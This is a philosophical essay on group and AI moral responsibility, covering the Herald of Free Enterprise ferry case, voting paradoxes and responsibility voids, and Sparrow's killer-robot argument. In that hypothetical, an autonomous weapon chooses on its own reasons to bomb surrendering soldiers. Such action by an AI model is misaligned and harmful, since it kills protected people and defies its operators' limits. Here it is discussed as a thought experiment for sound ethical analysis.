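# Pettit and List's conditions for group responsibility, and whether they close AI responsibility gaps

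## The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster and Pettit's three conditions

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a British car ferry that capsized on 6 March 1987, minutes after it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). The official inquiry had confirmed 188 of those deaths when it reported in September 1987. Philosophers know the disaster mainly through Philip Pettit's article *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). Pettit argued that an organised group, such as the company that ran the ferry, can be fit to be held responsible for a harm even when the people in it have good excuses.

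Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, began with three members of the crew. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were shut, but left the loading deck thinking he had seen the assistant bosun coming to close them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light there, so he assumed all was well when no one reported a problem. Sheen blamed all three, and the inquiry suspended the two officers' certificates. He then turned to the managers and directors of the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, and found the whole organisation "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Christian List, Pettit's co-author on group agency, quotes the phrase in *Group Responsibility* (2019) and adds that no court found anyone legally responsible on a scale that matched the harm.

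The Director of Public Prosecutions at first decided against manslaughter charges, but ordered a police investigation after a coroner's court returned a verdict of unlawful killing. In June 1989 he issued summonses against the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd, and seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to director level. The company's lawyers argued that only a natural person can commit manslaughter. Even so, according to the law report *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, nobody in court saw any conceptual difficulty in attributing a criminal state of mind to a corporation. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, let the charges stand, and Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, takes the court to have accepted that a company could be guilty of manslaughter.

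The trial still collapsed in October 1990. Turner told the jury that the evidence was not enough to convict the company or five of the seven individuals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun. The charge against the company failed because of the identification doctrine. Under this rule, as a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press explains, a prosecutor had to find a senior individual who was the company's "directing mind" and was personally guilty of the offence. Turner found no such person, and he would not combine several people's lesser faults into one grave fault of the company.

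The Court of Appeal left the doctrine in place ten years later. According to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, the judges held that a company could be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence only if an identified human being was proved guilty of the same crime. Parliament removed this requirement with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The conduct of senior management must form a substantial part of the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty of an offence.

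Harm done by an AI system can leave a similar shortfall in responsibility, since its developers, owners and users may each have an excuse at least as good as a ship's officer's. If a company can be fit to be held responsible without being human, the same conditions can be applied to a machine, and List sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated future robots could not meet them.

### What holding responsible means

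To hold an agent responsible, in Pettit's sense, is to treat it as a fit target of blame or credit. Causing harm is not enough to make something a fit target of blame, since a storm can sink a ship and a dog can ruin a carpet without either being to blame. Having to answer for harm is not enough either. Parents pay for a window that their small child breaks, and an employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake, even though they did nothing blameworthy. Pettit makes the same point about the law, where strict liability exposes people to costs for which they deserve no blame. So when a ferry company compensates bereaved families, it has answered for the deaths, but that does not settle whether it is to blame for them.

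List agrees that the ferry company was responsible for the 193 deaths, but he rejects inferring this merely from the fact that the individuals were not responsible enough. He uses the Herald to illustrate a responsibility gap, a case in which significant harm has occurred and there is too little responsibility to assign for it. On his account, the gap arose because nobody treated the company as something that could be responsible. But some harms may simply leave blame unassigned. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although no pedestrian, police officer or local official did anything wrong. Looking for a culprit there would be a mistake, and the crowd has too little structure to be one. Someone who thinks that only individuals can bear responsibility will say that the ferry disaster resembles the stampede. Answering that person requires an independent test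 of which things can bear responsibility at all.

### The three conditions

Pettit proposed such a test in 2007, and List and Pettit restated it in their book *Group Agency* (2011, chapter 7), from which the names below come. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- Normative significance: the agent is autonomous and faces a choice between options that are good or bad, right or wrong. Pettit's label in 2007 was "value relevance".
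- Judgmental capacity: the agent can understand, and get evidence about, the relative value of those options ("value judgment" in 2007).
- Control: the agent is able to choose on the basis of its judgments about value ("value sensitivity" in 2007).

Each condition explains a familiar reason for not holding someone responsible. Nobody earns praise or blame for picking one box of soap powder over an identical box, because nothing of value is at stake. A nurse who gives a drug that the manufacturer has mislabelled faces a weighty choice but has no way of knowing it. Someone who acts under a threat may know what is right but find it very hard to do. According to Pettit, an agent who entirely lacks judgmental capacity or control is exempt from blame. An agent in whom either is only impaired has an excuse, which reduces the blame without cancelling it.

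Fitness therefore comes in degrees, and Pettit insists that there is no sharp line between those who have it and those who lack it. He also separates control from free will. Control requires a general capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them, not the ability to have chosen otherwise at that moment given all the same causes. An agent can have this capacity and fail to use it, much as a horse may be able to run a mile in a given time and not manage it today.

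In 2019, List rearranged the conditions into moral agency, relevant information and free choice, which he treats as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Moral agency now includes the capacity to make normative judgments and be guided by them, and access to the facts is a separate condition. He adds that an agent meets the information condition if it had reasonable access to the information, which matters a good deal for a company that ignored its own captains. The content is otherwise close to the 2011 version.

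### How a group can meet them

Normative significance requires an autonomous agent, and sceptics first dispute whether a group can be one. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of what a group believes or wants is metaphorical. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that most workers are. List accepts this about the working class but denies that it is true of all groups. He defines an intentional agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those representations. The working class doesn't qualify because it has no procedure for settling on a belief or a plan. Companies, courts and states do have such procedures. They are group agents, meaning organised collectives that form their own goals and judgments and act on them.

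Pettit answers the objection that a company's judgments are just its members' judgments by appealing to a result about voting, which shows that a group can be led to a conclusion that most or even all of its members reject. If that is right, the group's view cannot simply be read off theirs. The rest of the condition is easily met, since companies regularly face choices between good and bad options, such as how much to spend on passenger safety.

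Pettit needs only a modest claim to show that groups have judgmental capacity. Members already put propositions to the group for decision, such as that sales will rise or that a second ship is affordable. They can also put propositions about value to it, such as that a timetable is unsafe or a practice unfair, and the group can endorse or reject them by its usual procedure. Many companies seldom do this, but the condition requires only the capacity, and a board that never discusses safety could still do so. In a later paper, *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit compressed the case into a syllogism: corporations are conversable agents, conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, so corporations are fit to be held responsible. An agent is conversable if others can engage it by giving it reasons and it can answer with its own.

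### Who controls what a company does

Control is the hardest of the three to establish, because a company has no hands. Pettit set out the objection himself, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Individuals do everything that a group agent does.
2. Individuals control what they do, including what they do on the group's behalf.
3. If individuals control an action, the group does not also control it.
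4. Therefore the group controls nothing that it does.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Pettit accepts the first two but denies the third, because he thinks things at two different levels can both control a single event. He gives the example of a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water is boiled over a flame. One molecule cracked the flask by striking the glass at the right spot with enough momentum to break a bond. But the boiling also explains the crack, because once the water was boiling, it was nearly certain that some molecule would strike in that way. If this molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass a moment later. Using an idea he developed with Frank Jackson, Pettit says that the boiling "programs for" the crack and the molecule implements it. The two explanations are compatible, but the boiling and the molecule aren't separate causes that combine,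 like two people pushing a car, since the boiling just is a great many molecules in motion.

A group can be related to its members as the boiling is related to the molecules. It adopts a policy, assigns someone to carry it out, names a deputy in case that person is ill, and has a supervisor check the result. These arrangements mean that the task will get done almost regardless of who is on shift. The group therefore controls whether somebody does the task, while the employee who does it controls the act itself.

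The example refutes premise 3 as a general principle, but it gives less support to the conclusion Pettit wants, because boiling water isn't responsible for anything. A responsible group must exercise control through its judgments about value, which means it must be able to change its arrangements because it judges them dangerous. That control comes from the group's procedures, not from physics. The analogy is also weak because employees, unlike molecules, can often refuse. Pettit accepts this, so he concludes that an employee who could have refused remains responsible too.

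### Designers, members and enactors

Pettit sorts that individual responsibility by role. Designers set up the group or shape its rules. Enactors carry out its decisions, or could have blocked them and did not. Members share in the group's responsibility because they belong to it. One person may fill all three roles, as when a founder still runs the firm. Pettit says this does not count anyone's guilt twice, because people are responsible for a different thing in each role. Designers are responsible for creating the group as it is, enactors for performing the harmful act, and the members, together as the group, for arranging matters so that somebody would perform it or for letting that happen.

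Pettit names three excuses that can leave the total responsibility of individuals, as designers and enactors, short of the harm done. People may be blamelessly ignorant, each knowing only part of the situation; they may reasonably believe that their actions make no difference; or they may act under pressure from superiors or each other. All three have a plausible counterpart on the Herald. The captain had no light to show him that the doors were open. Managers had already refused captains' requests for such lights, so a seaman could reasonably have thought another complaint useless. And a manager at Zeebrugge had written to officers urging them to get the ships away early.

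None of these excuses is complete. The assistant bosun overslept, and the officers temporarily lost their certificates. The disaster is therefore evidence that individual blame can fall well short of the harm done, but not that it can fall to zero.

Pettit would make up the shortfall at the level of the group partly because, if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that each had an excuse, and then do together what none could get away with alone. Eleven Journals (2009) reprinted his article with a set of responses, one of which objects that a fine on a ferry company ultimately falls on shareholders, staff or passengers. On this view, the fine is unfair if they don't deserve it, and if they do, a court can blame them individually, so there is no need to blame the company. The response suggests that the law should instead place duties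 on the officials best placed to change a firm's procedures, and hold them to those duties.

Pettit answered that designers and officials can have excuses as well, so the same loophole would reappear at their level. On fairness, he argued that membership brings at least a little influence over what a group does, and that this is enough to implicate each member's will in the result. This argument has some force for shareholders and for staff who have a say in the group's decisions. It has none for passengers, who bear the cost through higher fares even though they are not to blame.

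### Do only some companies qualify?

In another 2009 response, Bert van den Brink addressed the conditions themselves. He argued that Pettit had made his case only for groups whose members have a roughly equal say, such as a cooperative. In a hierarchy, the deckhands follow rules written by the people at the top. On this view, responsibility for the Herald disaster should lie only or mainly with the owners, board and management, not the deckhands.

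Pettit partly conceded this, agreeing that in some organisations a small group in charge is the real agent and everyone else is hired help, not members in the proper sense. But he denied that a group agent has to be egalitarian, and said that he had concentrated on egalitarian groups for convenience. His counterexample is a block of flats run by its owners. An elected committee proposes decisions, lawyers and auditors check them, and the ordinary owners have a period in which to object. Most owners never open the letter about the proposal. Still, a decision counts as the block's only if it gets through every stage, including the one where owners let it pass by staying silent. Pettit noted that medieval jurists thought along the same lines when they treated the city of Perugia as a single artificial person, although its constitution divided power among several bodies.

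Pettit then suggested that the Herald's deckhands may have been members too. Perhaps they were expected to warn management of dangers, or could have raised safety through their union. Settling either possibility would take evidence about the firm itself. Whether the deckhands were members affects who shares the blame as a member, but has little bearing on whether the group was fit to be held responsible. If they were hired help, the group agent was smaller, made up of the board and the managers, and it could still be fit.

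The same exchange raises another doubt, about consistency. Pettit describes group agents as noticing and correcting conflicts among their judgments, but many real organisations leave such conflicts unresolved. His account requires that a group not dismiss an inconsistency or overlooked evidence when someone points it out, though it does not require perfect coherence from companies or people. An organisation that always dismisses such challenges has a poor claim to be an agent of the relevant kind, so the objection does exclude some organisations. Pettit would add that blaming an organisation that falls short may still be worthwhile if blame would push it to improve.

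### The ferry company under the conditions

Townsend Thoresen easily meets the condition of normative significance, because lives depended on its decisions about how many officers to carry, how tight to make the timetable and whether to fit warning lights.

The company had the judgmental capacity that Pettit requires, because it had reasonable access to the facts. In 1983 the Herald's sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had sailed with its doors open after its assistant bosun fell asleep. Captains later sent memos asking for indicator lights on the bridge, and managers treated the idea as a joke. The company therefore had written evidence of the risk in its own offices. Turner found too little to show that any one senior person had seen an obvious risk and run it, but that finding concerned individuals' states of mind and doesn't change what evidence was available to the company.

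The 1983 sailing is also relevant to control. A man had been asleep on each of the two ships, so it is hard to blame the disaster on one man's lapse. With no indicator light and no system of positive reports, a ship was likely to sail with its doors open sooner or later, whoever was on duty. The boiling water is related to the molecule in the same way, though with higher odds. The company could also change the arrangement when it chose to, as it did when it fitted lights across the fleet within days of the disaster.

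Sheen's finding that directors had no clear idea of their duties raises one remaining difficulty. The more disordered a company is, the less able it is to gather evidence and act on it, so enough disorder begins to excuse the company, as ignorance excuses a person. Townsend Thoresen was not that disordered, since the warnings reached people with the authority to act, who read and rejected them.

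## A workers' vote on a safety device: can a decision leave no individual responsible?

Individuals bore some blame for the Herald disaster, but less than the harm warranted. The same is true of the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash, which philosophers discuss as similar cases (Da Silva, *Responsibility Gaps*, 2024). Pettit also described a small vote among workers for which, he argued, no individual is to blame. If he is right, the vote creates a responsibility void, a collective outcome for which none of the individuals involved is responsible.

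### Three questions and a pay cut

Three co-workers must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device for their workplace. They do not vote on the pay cut itself. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device is effective and whether the loss of pay is bearable. A majority settles each question, and the pay cut goes through if and only if all three answers are Yes. The workers judge as follows:

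| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | View of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | For under the rule, against in a direct vote |

Each worker thinks that one requirement fails, so each opposes the pay cut. But each rejects a different requirement, so every question gets two Yes votes out of three. The rule therefore produces a pay cut that all three workers would have rejected in a direct vote. Pettit coined the term "discursive dilemma" for this pattern, in which majorities on connected questions produce an inconsistent set of judgments. Legal theorists had already described a version of it as the doctrinal paradox.

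One might hope that a better voting rule would avoid the conflict. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do so while meeting all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of views that members might hold, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- Every member has equal weight.
- The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
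- The group's judgments are always complete and consistent.

In the proof for three workers, equal weight and the third condition together mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the group accepts a claim. Suppose first that two supporters are enough. On the votes in the table, the group then answers Yes to all three questions, so consistency requires it to accept the pay cut, which has no supporters. It must therefore accept any other claim with no supporters, and reject any claim that everyone supports. If all three workers find the danger serious and the device effective but the loss unbearable, the group has to deny that the danger is serious and still accept the pay cut, which is inconsistent.

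Suppose instead that two supporters are not enough. When two workers accept a claim, the third accepts its denial. The group has to accept one or the other, so it accepts the denial, which means one supporter must be enough. Now let one worker answer Yes to everything, a second deny only the danger, and the third deny only that the loss is bearable. The group denies the danger, which has two supporters, but accepts the pay cut, which has one, so it is inconsistent again.

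A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. The workers give up the third, because their answers to the three questions determine the group's verdict on the pay cut, whatever they think of the cut itself. Pettit uses this to show that a group's judgments are not a function of its members' judgments on the same matters, which supports his claim that a group can be an agent with views of its own. The group's verdict still follows from all the members' votes together with the rule, as List and Pettit accept, but nobody could work it out just by asking each worker about the pay cut.

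Pettit also uses the example to discuss blame. He imagines the spouses of the less well-off workers complaining that the pay cut is unfair. Each worker can reply that he or she opposed it and was in no position to see where the procedure would probably lead. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group. That conclusion does not follow from the impossibility theorem, since a group could have a view of its own while its members were still to blame for how they voted.

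### What each worker could have done

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, used game theory to test the claim about blame. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions hold:

- Agency: the person's conduct came from an autonomous choice.
- Causal contribution: the conduct was a cause of the outcome.
- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

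The later article *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) illustrates the conditions with people who fail them. A sleepwalker who makes a mess lacks agency, and a bank teller who could stop a robbery only by seriously risking her life has no reasonable alternative.

Their test for causation is whether an act was a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. All three workers pass this test. Each cast two of the six Yes votes, and every question passed by a single vote, so removing any one of them would have defeated the pay cut.

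The workers also had an alternative, since any one of them could have stopped the pay cut by voting No on all three questions. Given how the others voted, changing a single Yes would have been enough, but a worker who votes No throughout cannot contribute to the pay cut however the others vote. If the other two vote Yes on everything, the cut still passes, but the worker who voted No is not one of its causes. The avoidance condition therefore requires only that a person had a reasonable option that was less likely to contribute to the result, not that they could control it.

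So if voting No throughout was a reasonable option, all three workers are responsible, and there is no void. There could still be a shortfall, because Braham and van Hees define when someone bears some responsibility but not how much, and the three workers together could bear too little.

### Voting against one's own beliefs

But voting No on everything is dishonest. Worker A, who believes that the device works and that the loss is bearable, would have to deny both. Braham and van Hees call an option "eligible" if it is reasonable to expect someone to take it. A driver who hands over a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery the thief then commits, because refusing and risking death was not an eligible option.

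In 2009 they concluded that Pettit is right and no worker is responsible if insincere voting is not eligible, but that all three are responsible if it is always eligible. They complained that Pettit assumed the workers vote as they judge but took no position on whether workers should. They were reluctant to call insincere voting eligible when members are experts answering questions of fact, but thought it might well be eligible when people disagree about values or interests. For instance, voters often pass over their favourite candidate for one with a better chance of winning.

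Two of the workers' three questions, how serious the danger is and how effective the device is, are matters of fact. The third, whether the pay cut is bearable, depends largely on the workers' own interests. A and B both voted Yes on the third question, and either could have stopped the pay cut by changing that vote. C voted Yes only on the two questions of fact. If strategic voting is reasonable about interests but not about facts, then A and B are responsible, C is not, and there is still no responsibility void. Pettit's argument works only if the workers are obliged to vote honestly on all three questions.

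There is a case for such an obligation. If all three workers had voted No throughout, the group would have concluded that the danger was not serious, although two of the three thought it was. The group would have avoided an unwanted pay cut, but it would also have created a false record about safety, which it might rely on later.

Braham and van Hees argued more firmly against Pettit in their 2011 article *Responsibility Voids*. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, quote them as saying that much voting takes place in a strategic setting, where expressing opinions one does not hold is an eligible option. Braham and van Hees call Pettit's case a normative void because it exists only if a moral rule forbids strategic voting. They also describe epistemic voids, in which each person has a false but justified belief about the situation and so assigns zero probability to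 what actually happens. They consider the conditions for both too restrictive for voids to matter much in committees.

An epistemic void is the closest match for Pettit's claim that the workers could not see what the procedure would do. Suppose A was certain that at least one colleague also doubted the danger. A would then expect the pay cut to fail on that question and see no risk in answering the other two questions honestly. For the vote to be an epistemic void, all three workers would need to have been certain, with good reason, of something like this that was false. Pettit makes only the weaker claim that they could not see the likely effect. A worker who knows the rule knows that any Yes might help the pay cut pass, even if that seems unlikely.

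Workers who did not understand the rule would have a better excuse, but only until somebody counted the votes. If they then learned that a pay cut they all opposed had passed, and they had the power to reopen the question but did not use it, they would have failed to block a decision they could have blocked. Pettit himself counts people who do this as enactors.

The philosopher Frank Hindriks criticised Pettit in 2009 without relying on strategic voting. As Braham and van Hees report his argument, expressing a true proposition is always an eligible option, even for someone who does not believe it, so people can be responsible for their factual errors. Suppose the pay cut was wrong because the device does not work. Then A and C, who said it does, gave a false answer when a true one was available. If the three questions are the right ones and the pay cut was a mistake, a majority got at least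 one of them wrong.

This gives the spouses particular people to question, but it does not show that those people deserve blame. A and C may have relied on an engineer's careful but mistaken report. If the same excuse clears the nurse with the mislabelled drug, it should clear them too. Hindriks's argument works best against workers who could have found out the truth with reasonable effort. It also does not apply to a pay cut that is unfair for a reason none of the three questions covered. In that case the fault lies in the choice of questions, and the spouses should question whoever chose them.

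### A committee in which no vote is safe

Duijf and Van De Putte asked what happens if insincere voting is always allowed. They studied procedures like the workers', in which members answer several yes-or-no questions, a threshold number of votes settles each one, and the group's answers then determine the decision. They assumed that members know the procedure but know nothing about how the others will vote.

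On their definition, a member is responsible for a decision unless his or her vote "maximally avoids" it, meaning that no other vote is at least as good at avoiding the decision in every case and better in some case. Members can therefore be responsible even for a decision that passes by a wide margin. If all three workers vote Yes on everything, none of them could have changed the result alone, but each is responsible because voting No throughout would have been better at avoiding the pay cut.

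Under this definition, the workers' procedure can't produce a responsibility void. A worker maximally avoids the pay cut only by voting No on all three questions, and the cut can't pass unless at least two workers vote Yes on at least one question. So at least two workers are responsible whenever it passes.

Other procedures can have the same problem. Duijf and Van De Putte describe three experts who advise a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether it will create significant inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The majority decides each question. The government adopts the policy only if the group answers No to the first question and gives the same answer to the other two, so that there is a surplus exactly when society needs one. With 1 for Yes and 0 for No, in the order of the questions, the group opinions that lead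 to adoption are (0,1,1) and (0,0,0).

All three experts vote (0,1,0): no inequality, a surplus, and no need for it. The committee rejects the policy. Suppose this was a mistake. An expert is responsible only if some other vote would have been better at avoiding rejection. The obvious candidates are (0,0,0) and (0,1,1), since each supports adoption, but each does worse than (0,1,0) in some circumstances:

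| The other two experts vote | Result if the third votes (0,1,0) | Result if the third votes (0,0,0) | Result if the third votes (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) | Adopted | Rejected | Adopted |
| (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) | Adopted | Adopted | Rejected |

None of the remaining votes is better in every case either. Every expert has maximally avoided the rejection, so none is responsible for it, even though all were free to vote insincerely. The workers had a safe vote because a No could never help the pay cut pass. An expert has no such vote against rejection, because predicting a surplus helps the policy if the group thinks society needs a surplus and hurts it otherwise.

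The void can arise only when the committee rejects the policy. If the committee adopts the policy, at least two experts must have denied that it creates inequality, and each of them could have made adoption less likely by saying that it does. So on the same definition, somebody is always responsible for adopting the policy.

This void is peculiar, however, because if the experts voted honestly, they all thought the policy failed the test, and the committee did what they thought it should. Pettit's workers, by contrast, got a decision that none of them wanted. It is hard to accept that people who unanimously support a decision and bring it about have no responsibility for it. Duijf and Van De Putte acknowledge that their definition gives no special weight to personal convictions. A critic can reasonably take the example as a reason to change the definition.

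Their positive result is more useful for Pettit's case. They prove that a procedure of this kind never produces a void if its decision rule is monotonic, meaning that a Yes on a given question always counts in the same direction, whatever the answers to the others. The workers' rule is monotonic, unlike the farm committee's. They also show that when simple majorities settle each question, a procedure that always leaves somebody responsible always leaves a majority responsible.

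### Dictators, fragments and voids outside committees

Avoiding voids can leave responsibility fragmented, a drawback that Braham and van Hees identified in 2018. Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways, and the chair's vote for Ben breaks the tie. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but she is not responsible for the appointment of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for the appointment of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features.

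Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. The theorem applies only to decisions with at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a choice between a pay cut and no pay cut. It also treats every grouping of the outcomes as a feature for which someone might be responsible. Braham and van Hees admit that this is demanding, though their proof does not need every grouping. They would rule out dictators and voids but accept fragmentation, even though it makes it harder to say how much blame each person deserves.

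Dictators also appear in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), which uses a stricter test of responsibility. A person is responsible only if he or she had a strategy that would have guaranteed preventing the outcome. No worker meets this test in a simultaneous vote, because the other two could always have passed the pay cut without that worker. The vote would then leave a responsibility void even if insincere voting were allowed.

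Voting in turn sometimes helps. If A and B vote openly as in the table, C can stop the pay cut by voting No on the danger, and is responsible for not doing so. But if A and B both vote Yes on everything, C cannot stop the cut, and neither A nor B had a guaranteed way to stop it, so no one is responsible. When everyone can see the earlier moves, the only procedures with no gap are "elected dictatorships", in which the group in effect picks one person to decide alone. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, found that groups of more than two also need an elected dictatorship to keep several people from sharing responsibility for an outcome. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) applies the idea to three factories that together kill the fish. None is responsible when they act simultaneously, but when they act in turn, one is responsible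 in some sequences of moves because it could still have prevented the harm alone.

By 2018 Braham and van Hees had also become less confident that voids are rare. They conceded that their earlier arguments about normative and epistemic voids are "not very convincing" outside committees. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each chooses between two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure. Little is at stake in this case, but failures of coordination can do serious harm. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles's account of sharecropping in India, where a coordination problem helps to keep people poor.

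Ferry companies do not settle every safety question by committee vote, and neither do the many people who build and use an AI system. Braham and van Hees list the Herald among the corporate disasters in which a responsibility void would let culpable managers escape blame. They argue that even if such voids are uncommon, institutions should rule them out for serious harms, so that decision-makers have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

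## An autonomous weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers: can the machine be responsible?

Philosophers suspect that responsibility voids arise in collective decisions and in the use of AI systems, and Duijf's book *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022) treats both. The best-known AI case is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an uncrewed military aircraft flown by an advanced AI system. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine knew the situation and had reasons for attacking, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten enemy troops who were watching. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

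Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the people killed in it. He argues that an army that kills without anyone being responsible treats its enemies like vermin and gives their families no answer about who killed them and why. Isolated accidents do not violate this requirement, but using a type of weapon is wrong if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

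### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they might not be to blame. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. The machine may also learn from experience and make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

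An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the same holds for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. But the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. For Sparrow, an agent can be responsible only if it can be punished, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he finds it hard to imagine the robot suffering. The suffering would also have to matter morally, so that people would owe the robot compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare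 lives.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children act on their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to abandon that rule because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

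Sparrow's case for excusing the programmer and the commander depends on the premise that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This premise is too strong. Someone who hires a bodyguard he knows to be violent shares the blame when the guard beats up a stranger, even though the guard acted autonomously. Pettit likewise allows a company and its employee to be responsible for the same disaster, each for a different part in it.

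### Unpredictable machines and responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias had made a more general argument in 2004, which List quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. But nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that keeps learning will behave, so Matthias concluded that its makers and operators cannot be morally responsible or liable for what it does. He thought society could not realistically give up such machines and would therefore face a responsibility gap.

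List adapts a definition of this term from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap occurs when three things are true:

- An agent that does not count as a bearer of responsibility does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

The first clause excludes hurricanes because they are not agents, but it allows animals, so a bear that mauls a hiker can create a gap. Himmelreich and List accept this and add that some gaps are more worrying than others.

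A void requires that no individual be responsible at all. A gap is easier to produce because it can remain even if the commander is partly responsible. Closing the gap means either finding more responsibility among the people involved or treating the machine as responsible.

### What the commander could have avoided

List remarks that unpredictability alone does not excuse makers and operators, but he does not develop the point. Braham and van Hees's conditions support it, although neither Sparrow nor List applies them to the weapon. Under those conditions, people are responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, contributed causally and had a reasonable option that was less likely to contribute to it. The commander chose to send the aircraft, the soldiers would have survived the day if she had not, and she could have left it on the ground. An executive who approved the weapon for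 sale could have withheld it.

The commander could escape responsibility through ignorance only with a justified belief that such an attack was impossible. Matthias's own premise that learning machines are unpredictable makes that excuse hard to use, because anyone who knows this has no good reason to be certain that the machine will never bomb prisoners.

The commander also avoids responsibility if leaving the weapon unused was not a reasonable option. Suppose she must stop an enemy advance, and her only alternative is a human unit with a record of killing prisoners. Sending the machine is her best chance of avoiding the crime, and if it commits the crime anyway, she is not responsible on these conditions. Responsibility voids are therefore possible, but they require more than an unpredictable machine.

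A responsibility gap can remain even when the commander bears some of the blame. Suppose tests show that the weapon will attack surrendering troops on one in every 10,000 missions. A commander who takes that risk for a good military reason does something far less serious than a pilot who deliberately attacks such troops. If she sent a human pilot who posed the same risk, and the pilot attacked, she would bear a small share of the blame and the pilot would bear the rest. If she sends the weapon and it attacks, she still bears only that small share, and nobody bears the rest.

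### Too many people to answer for it

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm done by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people. On his account, people are "strictly answerable" for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care and perhaps an apology.

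Kiener bases this on John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver's reason to avoid hitting anyone also remains after the accident, and answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

Many people meet both requirements when an AI system does harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car would not have crashed without both flaws, and Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash. Testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed would be answerable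 too. That leaves too many people to hold to account, and choosing a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable.

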